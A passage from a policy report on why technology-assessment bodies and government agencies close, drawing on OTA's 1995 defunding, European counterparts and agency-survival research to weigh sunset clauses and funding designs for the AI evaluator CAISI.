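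In the Senate, the Democrat Ernest Hollings proposed to keep OTA running on $15 million while the Librarian of Congress planned a merger with GAO and the Government Printing Office. The plan would have taken another $7 million from GAO, which already faced a large cut. Mack objected that other sources could provide the same information. He also asked why OTA had never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge physics project that Congress had debated for years. Hollings answered that OTA could study only what committees requested, and that the committee chairmen who favoured the collider had not wanted a study, according to the Congressional Record (1995) for 20 July.

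The two chambers then had to reconcile a House bill that funded OTA with a Senate bill that did not. *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995), from AIP's FYI, said that all but one of the Republicans likely to take part in the negotiations had voted against OTA. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that the negotiators agreed with Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury".

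*Recent Developments and Updates* (1995), from AIP's FYI, explained that members could then only accept or reject the whole bill. To save OTA, the 220 representatives who had voted to keep it would have had to reject the funding for all of Congress. OTA had majority support in the House but too little among the few legislators who wrote the final text.

### The last months

OTA closed on 29 September 1995, the last working day of the fiscal year, although the law that ended its funding did not take effect until 19 November. The House heard on 6 September that the bill contained $6,115,000 for an orderly shutdown (Congressional Record, 1995). The Congressional Research Service lists only $3.6 million for fiscal 1996, so the rest was probably unspent money from the year before. OTA kept a small staff to finish the closure, with no funding after February 1996.

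Some staff left early, but most stayed to finish their studies. They expected to release 60 to 65 reports in 1995 instead of the usual 50. They shortened some studies and distributed others as photocopies or online because there was no time to print them. They had to abandon several large ones, including studies of United Nations peacekeeping and of how to protect against weapons of mass destruction held by terrorists or small states. Under the law that closed the office, employees who had not found new work could receive up to 60 days' extra pay.

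OTA's published reports remained available after the agency closed. Two government sales offices continued to supply them, according to a notice from the Office of Technology Assessment (1996), and Princeton University put a collection online. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, has kept another copy for decades, according to *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

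The law that closed OTA applied much the same rules to its unpublished material as to its office equipment. It gave the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings, control of all OTA's records and property, from "research materials" to photocopiers. The Architect then had to propose transferring them to other agencies of Congress that asked for them. These provisions did not require anyone to continue OTA's research or keep its data usable.

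### A law without an office

The 1972 law that created OTA is still in force. The U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (2024) prints the law's opening section, followed by a note on the office's "termination". Congress could therefore revive OTA by appropriating money, without passing a new law to establish it.

After an appropriation, congressional leaders would still have to appoint a new board, which would choose a director, who would then have to find staff and offices. The Congressional Research Service also suggested that Congress might want to state clearly that it meant to revive OTA, since the 1995 law had referred to its "abolition". The permanent mandate made revival legally simple, but it did not preserve OTA's funding, leadership, staff or offices.

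### Why Congress chose this office

OTA closed in 1995 because Congress wanted to cut its own budget, which does not mean it needed the money. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, pointed out that the spending bill was already $26 million below its limit, which was more than OTA's entire budget. The two rescue plans would also have saved about $7 million a year. Packard said the bill was a way of "showing the American people that we can downsize", and closing an entire agency did that more visibly than trimming one.

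OTA's studies were often too slow for legislators. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that reports came out after Congress had written the laws they were meant to inform. Herdman admitted that this sometimes happened, but said OTA's staff could provide interim reports or testify before a study was finished. The complaint was fair, since a two-year study takes as long as a whole Congress. But Congress had known about the delays for years, and even Walker thought OTA had done "a pretty decent job" on some long-term studies.

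It is harder to judge how much suspicion of bias mattered. Packard publicly praised OTA's staff as "good, solid professionals" and, like Mack, based his case for closing it on cost and duplication. Republicans also led the effort to save OTA in the House and co-sponsored the one in the Senate. But some who voted to close OTA may have remembered the dispute over missile defence. According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it had been biased.

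OTA's weak support best explains why Congress closed it but only shrank GAO, whose budget it planned to cut by 25% over two years. Congressional Quarterly wrote in early 1995 that OTA had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill". Few members had ever been able to order a study, and the Republicans who took over the committees in 1995 knew little about OTA. The House did not appoint its half of OTA's board that year.

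OTA's neutrality may have contributed to this weakness. John Gibbons, who had led OTA for 14 years, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* used OTA to test a theory of how an institution's structure shapes its experts' strategies. OTA's board gave its staff good reason to avoid offending either party. Both parties quoted its reports in debates, but neither depended on it.

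### Attempts to bring OTA back

Several members of Congress have tried to revive OTA since 2001. Some proposed new authorizations, although the old one was still in force, and others sought an appropriation directly.

| Year | Proposal | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | Rush Holt's bills to re-establish OTA | $20 million a year for six years | No action after referral to a subcommittee |
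| 2004 | Holt's amendment to create a similar center in GAO | $30 million | House rejected it, 252 to 115 |
| 2007 | Part of Senator Chuck Hagel's energy bill | $25 million a year for six years | No action after referral to a committee |
| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments to spending bills | $2.5 million each | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Mark Takano's amendment to a spending bill | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 223 to 179 |
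| 2017 | Takano's second amendment | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2019 | House spending bill for fiscal 2020 | $6 million | House passed it, but the final law left the money out |

SpaceRef reported the 2004 vote, and the other results come from the Congressional Research Service. The later amendments failed even though they would have provided less than an eighth of OTA's last full budget, even without adjusting for inflation. Each would have taken the money from other parts of Congress's budget, such as building maintenance, which gave some members a reason to vote against it.

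In 2019, a National Academy of Public Administration panel reviewed Congress's need for scientific advice and did not recommend reviving OTA. Panel member Michael McCord said Congress had chosen not to revive it for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether it would support a new office for long. Congress also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States in 1995 but later restored it, so a long closure does not rule out a revival.

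AI has renewed interest in OTA. On 29 October 2026, Takano and four other representatives introduced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). One of them, Jay Obernolte, is also the main sponsor of H.R. 9363. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) described the new bill as an attempt to help legislators deal with AI. Like the CAISI bills, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it.

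A new office would also need legislators who wanted to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that members should come to the office first with questions about future problems, and should ask them early. That would address the main weakness that made OTA easy to close. But short answers would take more staff time, which could leave less for long studies.

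### How much GAO has replaced

In 1995, OTA's opponents said that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and outside bodies could take over any essential work. They mostly proved wrong over the next 25 years. Congress used the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, more often at first but soon returned to its earlier level. The Congressional Research Service had scientific experts but mostly answered questions within days or weeks.

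GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed. Congress had allowed it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial, and GAO chose to study the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at US borders. Between then and April 2020, it published 16 assessments, or slightly less than one a year.

GAO's output grew more slowly than Congress's interest in it. In 2019, at Congress's request, GAO created a separate Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It planned to increase the team's staff from 49 to 70 by the end of that fiscal year, and eventually to between 100 and 140. At 140, the team would be almost as large as OTA, which was limited to 143 employees.

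The comparison makes GAO look better than it should because its team also audits federal science programmes and writes technical guides. OTA's 50 publications a year included many short papers, so they are not directly comparable with GAO's 16 assessments. The American Action Forum, a think tank, found that GAO's reports offered fewer policy options than OTA's had. GAO has therefore replaced part of OTA's work, but it took more than two decades to build a team of similar size.

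As of 2020, Congress had never passed a law giving GAO the task of assessing technologies, and had instead directed the work through reports attached to spending bills. GAO could take on the work because it had secure funding and a broad purpose. OTA, which Congress had created to do this work, still had its legal mandate but no money or staff.

### What the case means for AI evaluators

OTA's closure is good evidence that removing the sunset clause from H.R. 9363 would not be enough to protect CAISI. OTA's last full budget was $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, more than three times CAISI's current $10 million, yet a small group of appropriators still ended it after the House had voted to keep it. CAISI's supporters would need allies on the committees that write its budget as well as a majority that supports its mandate.

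CAISI is more exposed to the president than OTA was, because OTA belonged to Congress. The president could not dismiss OTA's director or stop its reports, but the administration has done both at CAISI. CAISI is better protected in another way, because AI companies want it to continue, while almost no organized group supported OTA.

This one case cannot show whether a sunset clause would have helped or harmed OTA. A seven-year limit would have forced a vote on its future in 1979, when Sasser was passing on complaints from colleagues. OTA might have closed 16 years earlier than it did, or it might have used the review to win over more members or to speed up its studies before its opponents took control.

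OTA's history also provides little evidence of how much a closure damages a benchmark time series. The 1972 law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, and OTA's staff mostly wrote assessments from existing evidence. A finished assessment keeps much of its value after its authors leave. Holt said in 2006, 11 years after the closure, that many of OTA's reports were still useful.

An AI evaluator would probably lose more from closing than OTA did. OTA's staff could shorten a study to meet the closing date, but researchers cannot compress a five-year survey into six months. A revived OTA could also begin with a new subject and new experts, whereas a revived evaluator would have to link new tests to old ones to continue its series, which would be very hard after 31 years.

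## How long technology-assessment bodies and agencies last

OTA existed for 23 years. European parliaments and governments began founding similar bodies in the 1980s, and most of them have lasted longer. Several started as trials, but no known closure happened because a term ran out. Studies of hundreds of American agencies suggest that an agency's survival depends heavily on who holds power and on whether a statute created it.

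### Eight European bodies

| Body | Founded | Starting terms | Host | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: OPECST | 1983 | Act of parliament, no end date | Both houses of parliament | No closure |
| Denmark: Board of Technology | 1986 | Act of parliament, limited in time | Independent public body | Permanent law in 1995; abolished in 2012; now a private foundation |
| Netherlands: Rathenau Institute | 1986 | Ministerial order | Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences | Took its present name in 1994 |
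| European Parliament: STOA | 1987 | Trial, by decision of the Parliament | European Parliament | Permanent in 1988 |
| United Kingdom: POST | 1989 | Charity for three years, then five-year terms in Parliament | Both houses of Parliament | Permanent in 2000 or 2001 |
| Germany: TAB | 1990 | Three-year trial under the Bundestag's rules of procedure | Research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract | Permanent in 1993, though the contract needs periodic renewal |
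| Switzerland: TA-SWISS | 1992 | Trial programme | Swiss Science Council, later the Swiss academies | Permanent under research law from 2000 |
| Flanders: Institute Society and Technology | 2000 | Decree of the Flemish parliament | Flemish parliament | Closed at the end of 2012; research moved to another institute |

At least five of the eight began with a trial or a renewable term, and all five became permanent. This took about a year at the European Parliament and about 12 years in Britain. Only the Danish body later closed, 17 years after a law made it permanent.

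A trial gives staff time to show that their work is useful. But these cases may make trials look safer than they are, because a body that closed after two years would have left few traces.

#### Denmark

On 15 November 2011, the Danish government and five other parties, from the far left to the free-market right, agreed to add 300 million kroner to a research reserve. They would pay for this partly by ending the Board of Technology's grant, according to the draft repeal bill of the Folketing, Denmark's parliament. Three days later, the heads of the Board's sister bodies protested in an open letter from their European network, EPTA (2011), but the parties kept to the deal. The research minister, Østergaard (2012), said in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, the statement introducing the bill, that the parties also wanted to free up the field the Board had covered.

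Parliament had been losing interest in the Board for years. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* attributes this to a growing divide between left and right, which reduced demand for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply over five years. A private foundation took over the Board's work on 20 June 2012, seven months after the deal. The foundation depended on outside funding and expected a yearly turnover of about 9 million kroner, equal to 3% of the increase in the research reserve. If the old grant was of similar size, ending it covered only a small part of that increase.

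#### Flanders

The Flemish institute closed after a political review. In November 2010, the leadership of the Flemish parliament set up a working group of all democratic parties to examine three institutes attached to the parliament. The Green representative left in May 2011, complaining that the group had concluded too hastily that the institutes should close. According to EPTA, the leadership decided on 24 October 2011 to close the technology institute by the end of 2012, on the grounds that a parliament should not finance research that others could do better. *Flemish parliament decides to close research-based advice centre* (Research Professional News, 2011) reported that all research would stop.

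In July 2012, the Flemish government agreed to move the research of the parliament's technology-assessment institute to VITO, a technological research institute, along with much of the budget. The staff, who had not known for nine months whether their work would continue, could apply their experience there. The parliament had planned to replace the institute's advice with a committee of legislators and scientists, but it soon dropped the idea and so lost a service its members had used.

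#### The United Kingdom

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), by contrast, became permanent in stages. Members of Parliament had visited OTA in Washington and wanted something similar, but POST began in 1989 as a charity funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. Both houses took over the funding in 1992 and put the office on five-year terms. EPTA dates the decision to make it permanent to 2000, after a House of Commons committee had examined its work, while Science in Parliament (2013) gives 2001, possibly because the two houses acted at different times.

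Legislators wanted more of POST's work, which helped its case. Its staff already knew several of the scientific subjects that became political disputes around the turn of the century. It was also cheap to run, with a director, six specialists, two assistants and usually five or six visiting fellows around 2012, according to EPTA. Members of Parliament held 14 of the 18 seats on its board, which gave them a direct stake in its work.

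Delvenne, Charlier, Rosskamp and colleagues found in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies* (2015) that the Flemish closure ran counter to the growth of technology assessment elsewhere in Europe, although it coincided with the change in Denmark. Both bodies had already been through a review or change of law, but neither that nor a permanent mandate protected them once the legislators who paid for them no longer wanted their work.

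### How often bodies close

Researchers who study how long agencies last usually work with the hazard rate, the probability that a body existing at the start of a year is closed during that year. This lets them include bodies that still exist, whose final lifespans are unknown. Averaging the lifespans of closed bodies alone would underestimate how long agencies last.

Of the eight European bodies and OTA, three had closed by 2024 and six were still working. By then the nine had existed for about 278 years in total, which gives a rough hazard rate of 1.1% a year. With so few closures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.2%.

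The first large American study found an even lower rate. In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that 27 of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, which is 15% in 50 years, or about 0.3% a year. Some later accounts give the figure as 27 of 421, a total that also includes agencies founded after 1923.

Kaufman compared only the two end years, so his method could not detect an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoids both problems by following 426 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, year by year. By the end, 251 of them had closed. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis gives it as 62%. Among the agencies Lewis could use for the main analysis, closures come to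 about 3.9% a year.

The American rate is higher partly because Lewis also counted an agency as closed if it lost its name, location and functions in a reorganization, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. The Flemish institute would also count as closed by that standard. The rate for the nine technology-assessment bodies may also be lower because they were small, or because bodies that failed early are missing from the list.

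### What raises or lowers the risk

Lewis used a model that starts with a baseline risk for an agency of a given age and multiplies it by a factor for each of the agency's circumstances:

yearly risk = baseline risk at that age × *e*^(sum of the coefficients that apply)

For example, the coefficient for agencies that Congress created by law is −0.73. Since *e*^(−0.73) is 0.48, such an agency had about half the risk of one created by executive action, other circumstances being equal. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed the data without the agencies meant to be temporary. The table gives the main effects from both studies.

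| Circumstance | Yearly risk of closure | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Created by law instead of executive action | About half | Lewis |
| Created by law instead of a department's order | About half | Carpenter and Lewis |
| President from a different party than at the founding | 67% higher | Lewis |
| President and Congress from the same party | About twice as high | Lewis |
| Country at war | 2.6 times as high | Lewis |
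| Designed to be temporary | 3.7 times as high | Lewis |
| Federal deficit larger by $100 billion, in 1995 dollars | About a third lower | Carpenter and Lewis |

#### Political turnover and legal form

An agency is most at risk of termination when the party that founded it loses both the White House and Congress. Its risk is then about 2.8 times that of an agency whose founding party still controls both, based on Lewis's coefficients. Lewis reports a 236% increase for the combined effect of turnover and one-party control, but apparently got this figure by adding the separate percentage increases, although the effects multiply in the model.

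Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found a similar pattern in federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to end when the parties' strength in Congress had shifted from what it was when the programme began.

CAISI has had several of these risk factors. The Commerce Department created it under a Democratic president, without legislation, and from January 2025 it worked under a Republican president whose party controlled both houses of Congress. The new administration renamed it instead of closing it, so these factors make closure more likely but not certain.

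A statute might not halve CAISI's risk of being closed either. It would make closure harder, because closing an agency established by law normally takes another law. But Congress may mostly write laws for agencies that already have broad support, and those would have lasted longer even without one.

#### Deficits

The finding on deficits is surprising because politicians usually justify closing an agency as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis argue that closing one often costs money at first. The government has to pay departing staff, move unfinished work to other offices and sometimes win over opponents with new spending. When money is short, politicians may avoid those costs.

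This evidence is weaker than the evidence on legal form. When Carpenter and Lewis also accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant in one of their three models. The closure of the OTA also went against the pattern, since it happened during a drive by Congress to cut spending. Closing a small office costs little because there are few staff to compensate, so a large deficit may offer it little protection.

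#### Age

Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination was low in its first year and about twice as high in its fifth, then fell unevenly to less than half the fifth-year level by the tenth. The risk in the second year was about the same as in the fifth, so the exact peak is uncertain. Political scientists had long assumed instead that the risk was highest just after an agency's founding and lowest when it was old.

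They explain the pattern with a model of how politicians learn. A politician founds an agency without knowing how well it will work and then watches for scandals and failures, which are rare. Closing the agency is expensive and hard to undo, so the politician waits until the accumulated failures outweigh both the cost of closure and the value of waiting for more information. Few agencies reach that point in their first year. Those that perform badly reach it within several years, and politicians have little reason to close most of those that remain.

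The risk that a federal loan programme will end follows a similar curve with a later peak. Corder's *Duration models* examined the loan and loan-guarantee programmes in a federal catalogue from 1974 onwards. The risk rose until programmes were about ten years old and then fell almost to zero.

If AI evaluators follow the same pattern, the five-year limit in H.R. 9363 would put the renewal vote near the age when the risk of termination is highest. Carpenter and Lewis excluded temporary agencies, so those cannot explain the peak at five years. By their estimates, a vote in year ten would be safer, but a vote in year 12 would be almost as risky as one in year five. A later vote would at least give slow measurements more time to produce results.

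### Do agencies with an end date live shorter lives?

Many temporary agencies had a single task to finish, so their higher closure rate in Lewis's data does not mean that an end date destroys useful bodies. Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation, for example, to sell the assets of failed savings banks, and it closed when that job was done.

In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) studied 63 federal bodies founded between 1933 and 1936, during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All began in the same economic crisis and under the same party, which makes the comparison more direct by removing some of the differences that complicate other studies.

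| New Deal bodies | Number | Average lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| With a sunset clause | 11 | 21.6 years |
| Without a sunset clause | 52 | 29.8 years |
| Created by law | 25 | 36.9 years |
| Not created by law | 38 | 22.8 years |
| Created for emergency relief | 8 | 8.1 years |

Bodies with a sunset clause lasted about eight years less on average, but still more than two decades. These simple averages do not separate the effect of the clause from other causes. For instance, if several of the short-lived relief bodies had sunset clauses, those bodies could account for much of the gap. The averages also count the 16 bodies that still existed in 2007 only up to that year, so some true lifespans are longer.

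The New Deal record also complicates the findings on political turnover. Democrats founded these bodies, and 83% of those that closed did so under a Democratic president and Congress. More than half of the 63 were gone within 12 years, before any Republican president or Congress could close them. Once the Depression and the war had changed the government's priorities, even the founders no longer needed many of them. An AI evaluator could likewise lose its original supporters if they came to think that companies or another office could do its work.

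### Adding renewals to the yearly risk

A simple calculation can compare an evaluator that faces only ordinary yearly risks with one that must also win renewals. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, and the body must pass *k* renewals that each succeed with probability *r*, its chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T* · *r*^*k*

With a hazard rate of 3% and no renewals, 74% of bodies would survive ten years. If they also had to be renewed after the fifth and tenth years, with a 90% chance each time, only 60% would survive. The two renewals would lower survival as much as raising the hazard rate from 3% to 5%. The table gives other cases, with a renewal every five years.

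| Yearly hazard rate | Ten years, no renewals | Ten years, two renewals | Twenty years, no renewals | Twenty years, four renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 73% | 82% | 54% |
| 3% | 74% | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| 4% | 66% | 54% | 44% | 29% |

The same formula can be used to compare the protection a statute gives with the risk its sunset clause adds. Suppose CAISI has an annual hazard rate of 4% without a statute, and a law halves that rate but requires two renewals in ten years. CAISI's chance of surviving the ten years would be 66% with or without the law. A permanent law would raise it to 82%.

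These results hold only if renewals add to the ordinary risk. Renewals might partly replace it, because opponents who know a vote is coming may leave the office alone until then. If renewals lowered the hazard rate in other years from 3% to 1%, about 73% of bodies would survive ten years, almost the same as with no renewals. Nobody has measured this effect for AI evaluators, and the 90% chance of renewal is only an example.

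If 3% of evaluators closed each year, about one in four would close before completing a ten-year study. Those that stayed open could still lose staff or miss survey rounds.

### A body that came back after 14 years

The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends improvements to federal agencies' procedures, such as those for writing rules and deciding individual cases. Congress created it in 1964, and it started work in 1968. It had issued about 200 recommendations by 1995, when Congress ended its funding. It closed a month after OTA.

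As with OTA, Congress left the founding law in place. In 2004, Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, from opposite sides of the court, testified in favour of reviving the Conference, which Scalia had once chaired. Congress authorized money that year and again in 2008, but did not appropriate any until 2009. The Senate confirmed a new chairman in March 2010, and the Conference resumed its work.

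The revival gives supporters of a closed office some hope, but the Conference did not have a new chairman until more than five years after the new authorization of appropriations. It could also restart fairly easily because its new recommendations did not have to be comparable with its old ones, as the results in a benchmark time series do.

### What the counts miss

The number of closures depends on what counts as the end of an agency. Libgober (2020) calls this the main difficulty in the debate over agency survival and asks whether an agency has died if its old staff do the same work under a new legal name. If survival means that the work continues, the Danish and Flemish bodies could count as survivors. OTA would then be the only closure among the nine, and the group's estimated hazard rate would fall below 0.4%.

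Neither these studies nor those of state sunset laws recorded whether anyone kept a closed body's data or continued its measurements. A transfer like the one to VITO might preserve a series of measurements if the staff and archive moved together, and a body that kept its name could still abandon its old tests.

Carpenter and Lewis considered counting an agency as closed if budget cuts had made it ineffective. They decided against it, partly because they thought such cases were rare and often led to formal closure anyway. That choice suits a study of whether agencies exist, but it leaves out the kind of damage that CAISI suffered in 2026.

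## Ways to write a mandate so that measurement survives

A mandate can make an evaluator harder to close, or it can make the measurements easier for someone else to continue. The ideas Transformer described for CAISI, such as a statute, a larger budget or a move out of NIST, would mostly make it harder to close. Making the measurements easier to continue is often cheaper, and it also helps when an office stays open but loses its staff.

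### A review in place of automatic expiry

Legislators can keep the deadline in a sunset clause but remove the automatic closure. An outside body then reviews the office by that date, and the office continues unless the legislature passes a law to end it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, but the office does not close if the evaluation is late. Texas likewise reviews its river authorities under its sunset law without threatening to abolish them.

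Legislators can ignore a review more easily than a deadline, so a poor office might survive because nobody acts to close it. But expiry dates have not reliably produced careful reviews either, as Congress's renewals of surveillance powers showed. Congress could make a review harder to ignore by assigning it to GAO and requiring GAO to publish the result. H.R. 9363 already requires a yearly report with the center's goals and the metrics for judging its work, which GAO could check.

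### A longer term with an early decision

If legislators insist on an end date, they can set a longer term and schedule the renewal decision two years before the term ends. The 2015 cyber law's term ended in September 2025, and 14 months later Congress was still passing short extensions. If that dispute had started two years before the end, it could have run for 14 months without a lapse. The chemical-security programme would have lapsed even with two years' notice, since Congress has not revived it in more than three years.

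The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a milder version of this design. Every five years, Congress renews the agency's power to charge drug companies fees, and the FDA has to submit its proposal more than eight months before that power expires. In 2022, Congress still didn't renew it until the last day.

An early date cannot force a decision, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A law could require a quick vote on every renewal bill, but either chamber can change its own rules. The early date would still give staff two years' notice and leave time to link the old tests to a successor's tests.

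In the earlier example of an office with a 3% yearly risk of closure, replacing the two five-year renewals with a single renewal at year seven would raise the office's chance of surviving ten years from 60% to 66%. But Congress might have to wait two more years for a bad office to expire.

### An end date for powers but not for data

The case for a sunset is strongest for powers over companies, because a mistaken rule does harm for as long as it lasts, and much weaker for an archive of test scores. Congress could therefore let an evaluator's special powers expire but continue its measurements. The 2015 cyber law does this on a small scale. It still protects information that companies shared before it expired. The chemical-security law made no lasting provision for its data, and the records were unusable within about three years.

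For CAISI, the temporary part of a law could include the special hiring power and any future power to demand access to models. The permanent part would require NIST to repeat a core set of tests and keep the records. It would also need to let NIST sign testing agreements with developers, since a series limited to open-weight models would miss much of the frontier.

Six specialists for this work would cost about $1.1 million a year at the British employment costs used earlier, excluding computing. The accountability risk is that NIST keeps running a test that nobody needs, so Congress could require the agency to justify each series every few years.

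### Money without an end date

Congress can make an appropriation available for several years or until the agency has spent it. An evaluator could then use leftover money to keep a survey going through a government shutdown. Money without an expiry date also cannot lapse while the White House budget office delays its release, as the Institute of Education Sciences' funds did in 2026.

The U.S. Congress can take back unspent money. The Rescissions Act of 2025 cancelled $33 million left over from a fiscal 2024 appropriation for international organizations and $169 million from the 2025 one. These cuts applied only to "unobligated balances", meaning money the agency had not yet committed. An evaluator would therefore protect a five-year survey better by signing the contract early than by saving the money. The government could still cancel the contract, but it might have to pay the contractor's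 costs.

Members of Congress give up some control when they fund an office for several years at once, because they can no longer rely on the yearly budget to correct it. They may also see a large unspent balance as proof that the office has too much money.

### Advance appropriations: the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

An advance appropriation provides money now for a fiscal year that starts later. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) is the best test of how well advance appropriations protect an institution from politics. Congress authorized CPB in 1967 as a private non-profit to pass federal money to public television and radio stations.

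According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026), a commission had recommended funding the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) with a tax on television sets, to keep its income out of the yearly budget process. Congress chose appropriations instead. In 1975, it began providing them two years ahead, rather than the five President Ford had proposed, so that CPB could plan and politicians would have less influence over programmes.

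The arrangement lasted for half a century. In 2025, Congress provided $535 million for fiscal 2027, then cancelled it on 24 July along with the money for 2026. Communications Daily's *Senate Appropriations Advances FY26 Funding Bill Without CPB Money* (2025) put the total at $1.1 billion and described the vote as narrow. CPB lost the money before either fiscal year had begun, and most of its jobs ended 68 days after the cancellation.

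Because the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) was funded in advance, its opponents had to pass a law to cancel the money, whereas Congress can end an ordinary yearly appropriation by leaving it out of the next bill. But a rescission requested by the president needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most spending bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A party that holds the White House and both chambers may therefore find it easier to cancel advance funding than to defeat an ordinary appropriation in negotiations. An AI evaluator with advance funding would have the same weakness.

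#### The fight over the board

The White House also tried to dismiss three of CPB's directors in April 2025. Four of the nine seats were already empty, so the dismissals would have left two directors, too few to make decisions. CPB argued that the president could not remove directors of a private corporation. A court denied its request for a temporary order against the dismissals, and the case was still unresolved when CPB decided to close.

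The law that created the board had almost no rules for removing directors, except that they lost their seats if they missed half the meetings in a year. A mandate for an evaluator could set clearer rules for removal and let the remaining members act when seats are empty. But the courts might not uphold limits on the president's power to remove members.

#### What outlived the corporation

A week after the rescission, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 25 to 3 for a spending bill with no money for CPB. Private donations were too small to keep CPB open, and its board voted unanimously on 10 December to dissolve it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026). CPB (2026) said that an unfunded corporation would have remained "vulnerable to additional attacks". An AI evaluator that existed only on paper could also be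 vulnerable, since a later administration could use its name to give weight to poor tests.

Most of the stations survived because they had other income. CPB's station grants provided 10.6% of public television's revenue and 6% of public radio's in fiscal 2024, although some rural stations depended on them much more. South Dakota's public broadcaster laid off a presenter and cancelled her show, but listeners' donations later paid for her to return as a podcaster (Folkenflik, 2026, *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*).

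Congress also kept two related programmes. TV Technology's *Congress Approves Funding for Public Broadcasting Emergency, Educational Programs* listed $48 million for emergency alerts and $31 million for children's educational media. Each had its own budget line and its own supporters. A benchmark series might survive the same way if Congress funded it separately from the rest of CAISI.

### Fees from AI companies

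Fees could free an evaluator from yearly appropriations if the law let it spend the money without further approval. The Great American AI Act draft would do this for CAISI. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to regulate AI companies and fund it with registration fees, annual assessments and penalties. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

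Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* suggested that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on AI into a shared fund. That small share came to about $10 million to $50 million per company, so one company's payment could match or exceed CAISI's whole appropriation.

Industry funding risks capture, in which the office starts to serve the companies that pay for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compared industry funding with the funding of credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking payment from the companies they rated. FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US stockbrokers, requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board. But public members can develop conflicts of interest too, and the board may then gradually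 change its priorities.

Fees have not made the FDA independent of politics either, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) argued that they leave the agency more vulnerable. The FDA negotiates the fee terms with the drug industry before each five-year renewal, which gives companies regular influence over its priorities.

An AI evaluator would have far fewer payers than the FDA. If five companies paid equal shares and one stopped, the evaluator would lose a fifth of its fees. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by making payment compulsory, fixing the rate in law and giving payers no say over tests. Voluntary payments would be much riskier, because a company could stop paying after a bad result.

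### A contractor or foundation as host

A federally funded research and development center is a laboratory or institute that a university, non-profit or company runs for the government under a long-term contract. NIST already has one for cybersecurity, run by the non-profit MITRE. Such a center could hire AI specialists outside the civil-service rules, and the White House could not dismiss them directly.

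The government could still end the contract or stop paying for it. US procurement rules have normally limited each agreement to five years, so the center would also need renewals. Germany's technology-assessment office has worked under a renewable contract since 1990, which suggests that renewals can be routine when parliament wants the work. Denmark's office became a private foundation and survived, but had to find its own funding.

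The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) doubts that any of the usual hosts is safe. It notes that Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and argues that industry-funded bodies drift towards consensus. It also cites the US AI Safety Institute as a government body that officials "dismantled", but that word is too strong because CAISI continued the institute's testing.

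A contractor is harder for the public to supervise because freedom-of-information law often does not cover its internal records. It may also want work from the companies it tests. A contractor would be better suited to running a long-running population survey than to testing unreleased models, provided NIST owned the data and could give the work to someone else.

### Copies held by partner evaluators abroad

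A foreign partner could continue a series if it already held the tests, the settings and the past results. An agricultural research center in Syria protected its seed collection in a similar way, by storing duplicates in the Svalbard vault in Norway. After war cut the center off from its own collection near Aleppo, it withdrew the duplicates in 2015 and used them to rebuild the collection elsewhere.

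The British and American evaluators already test some models together, as they did with Kimi K3. To maintain a series of measurements jointly, they would also both have to run the same few older models every year, because using the same questions does not by itself ensure that their scores are comparable. Agreements with developers would need to name both offices, so that either would keep its access if the other closed. H.R. 9363 would let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries, but that permission would expire with the rest of the section.

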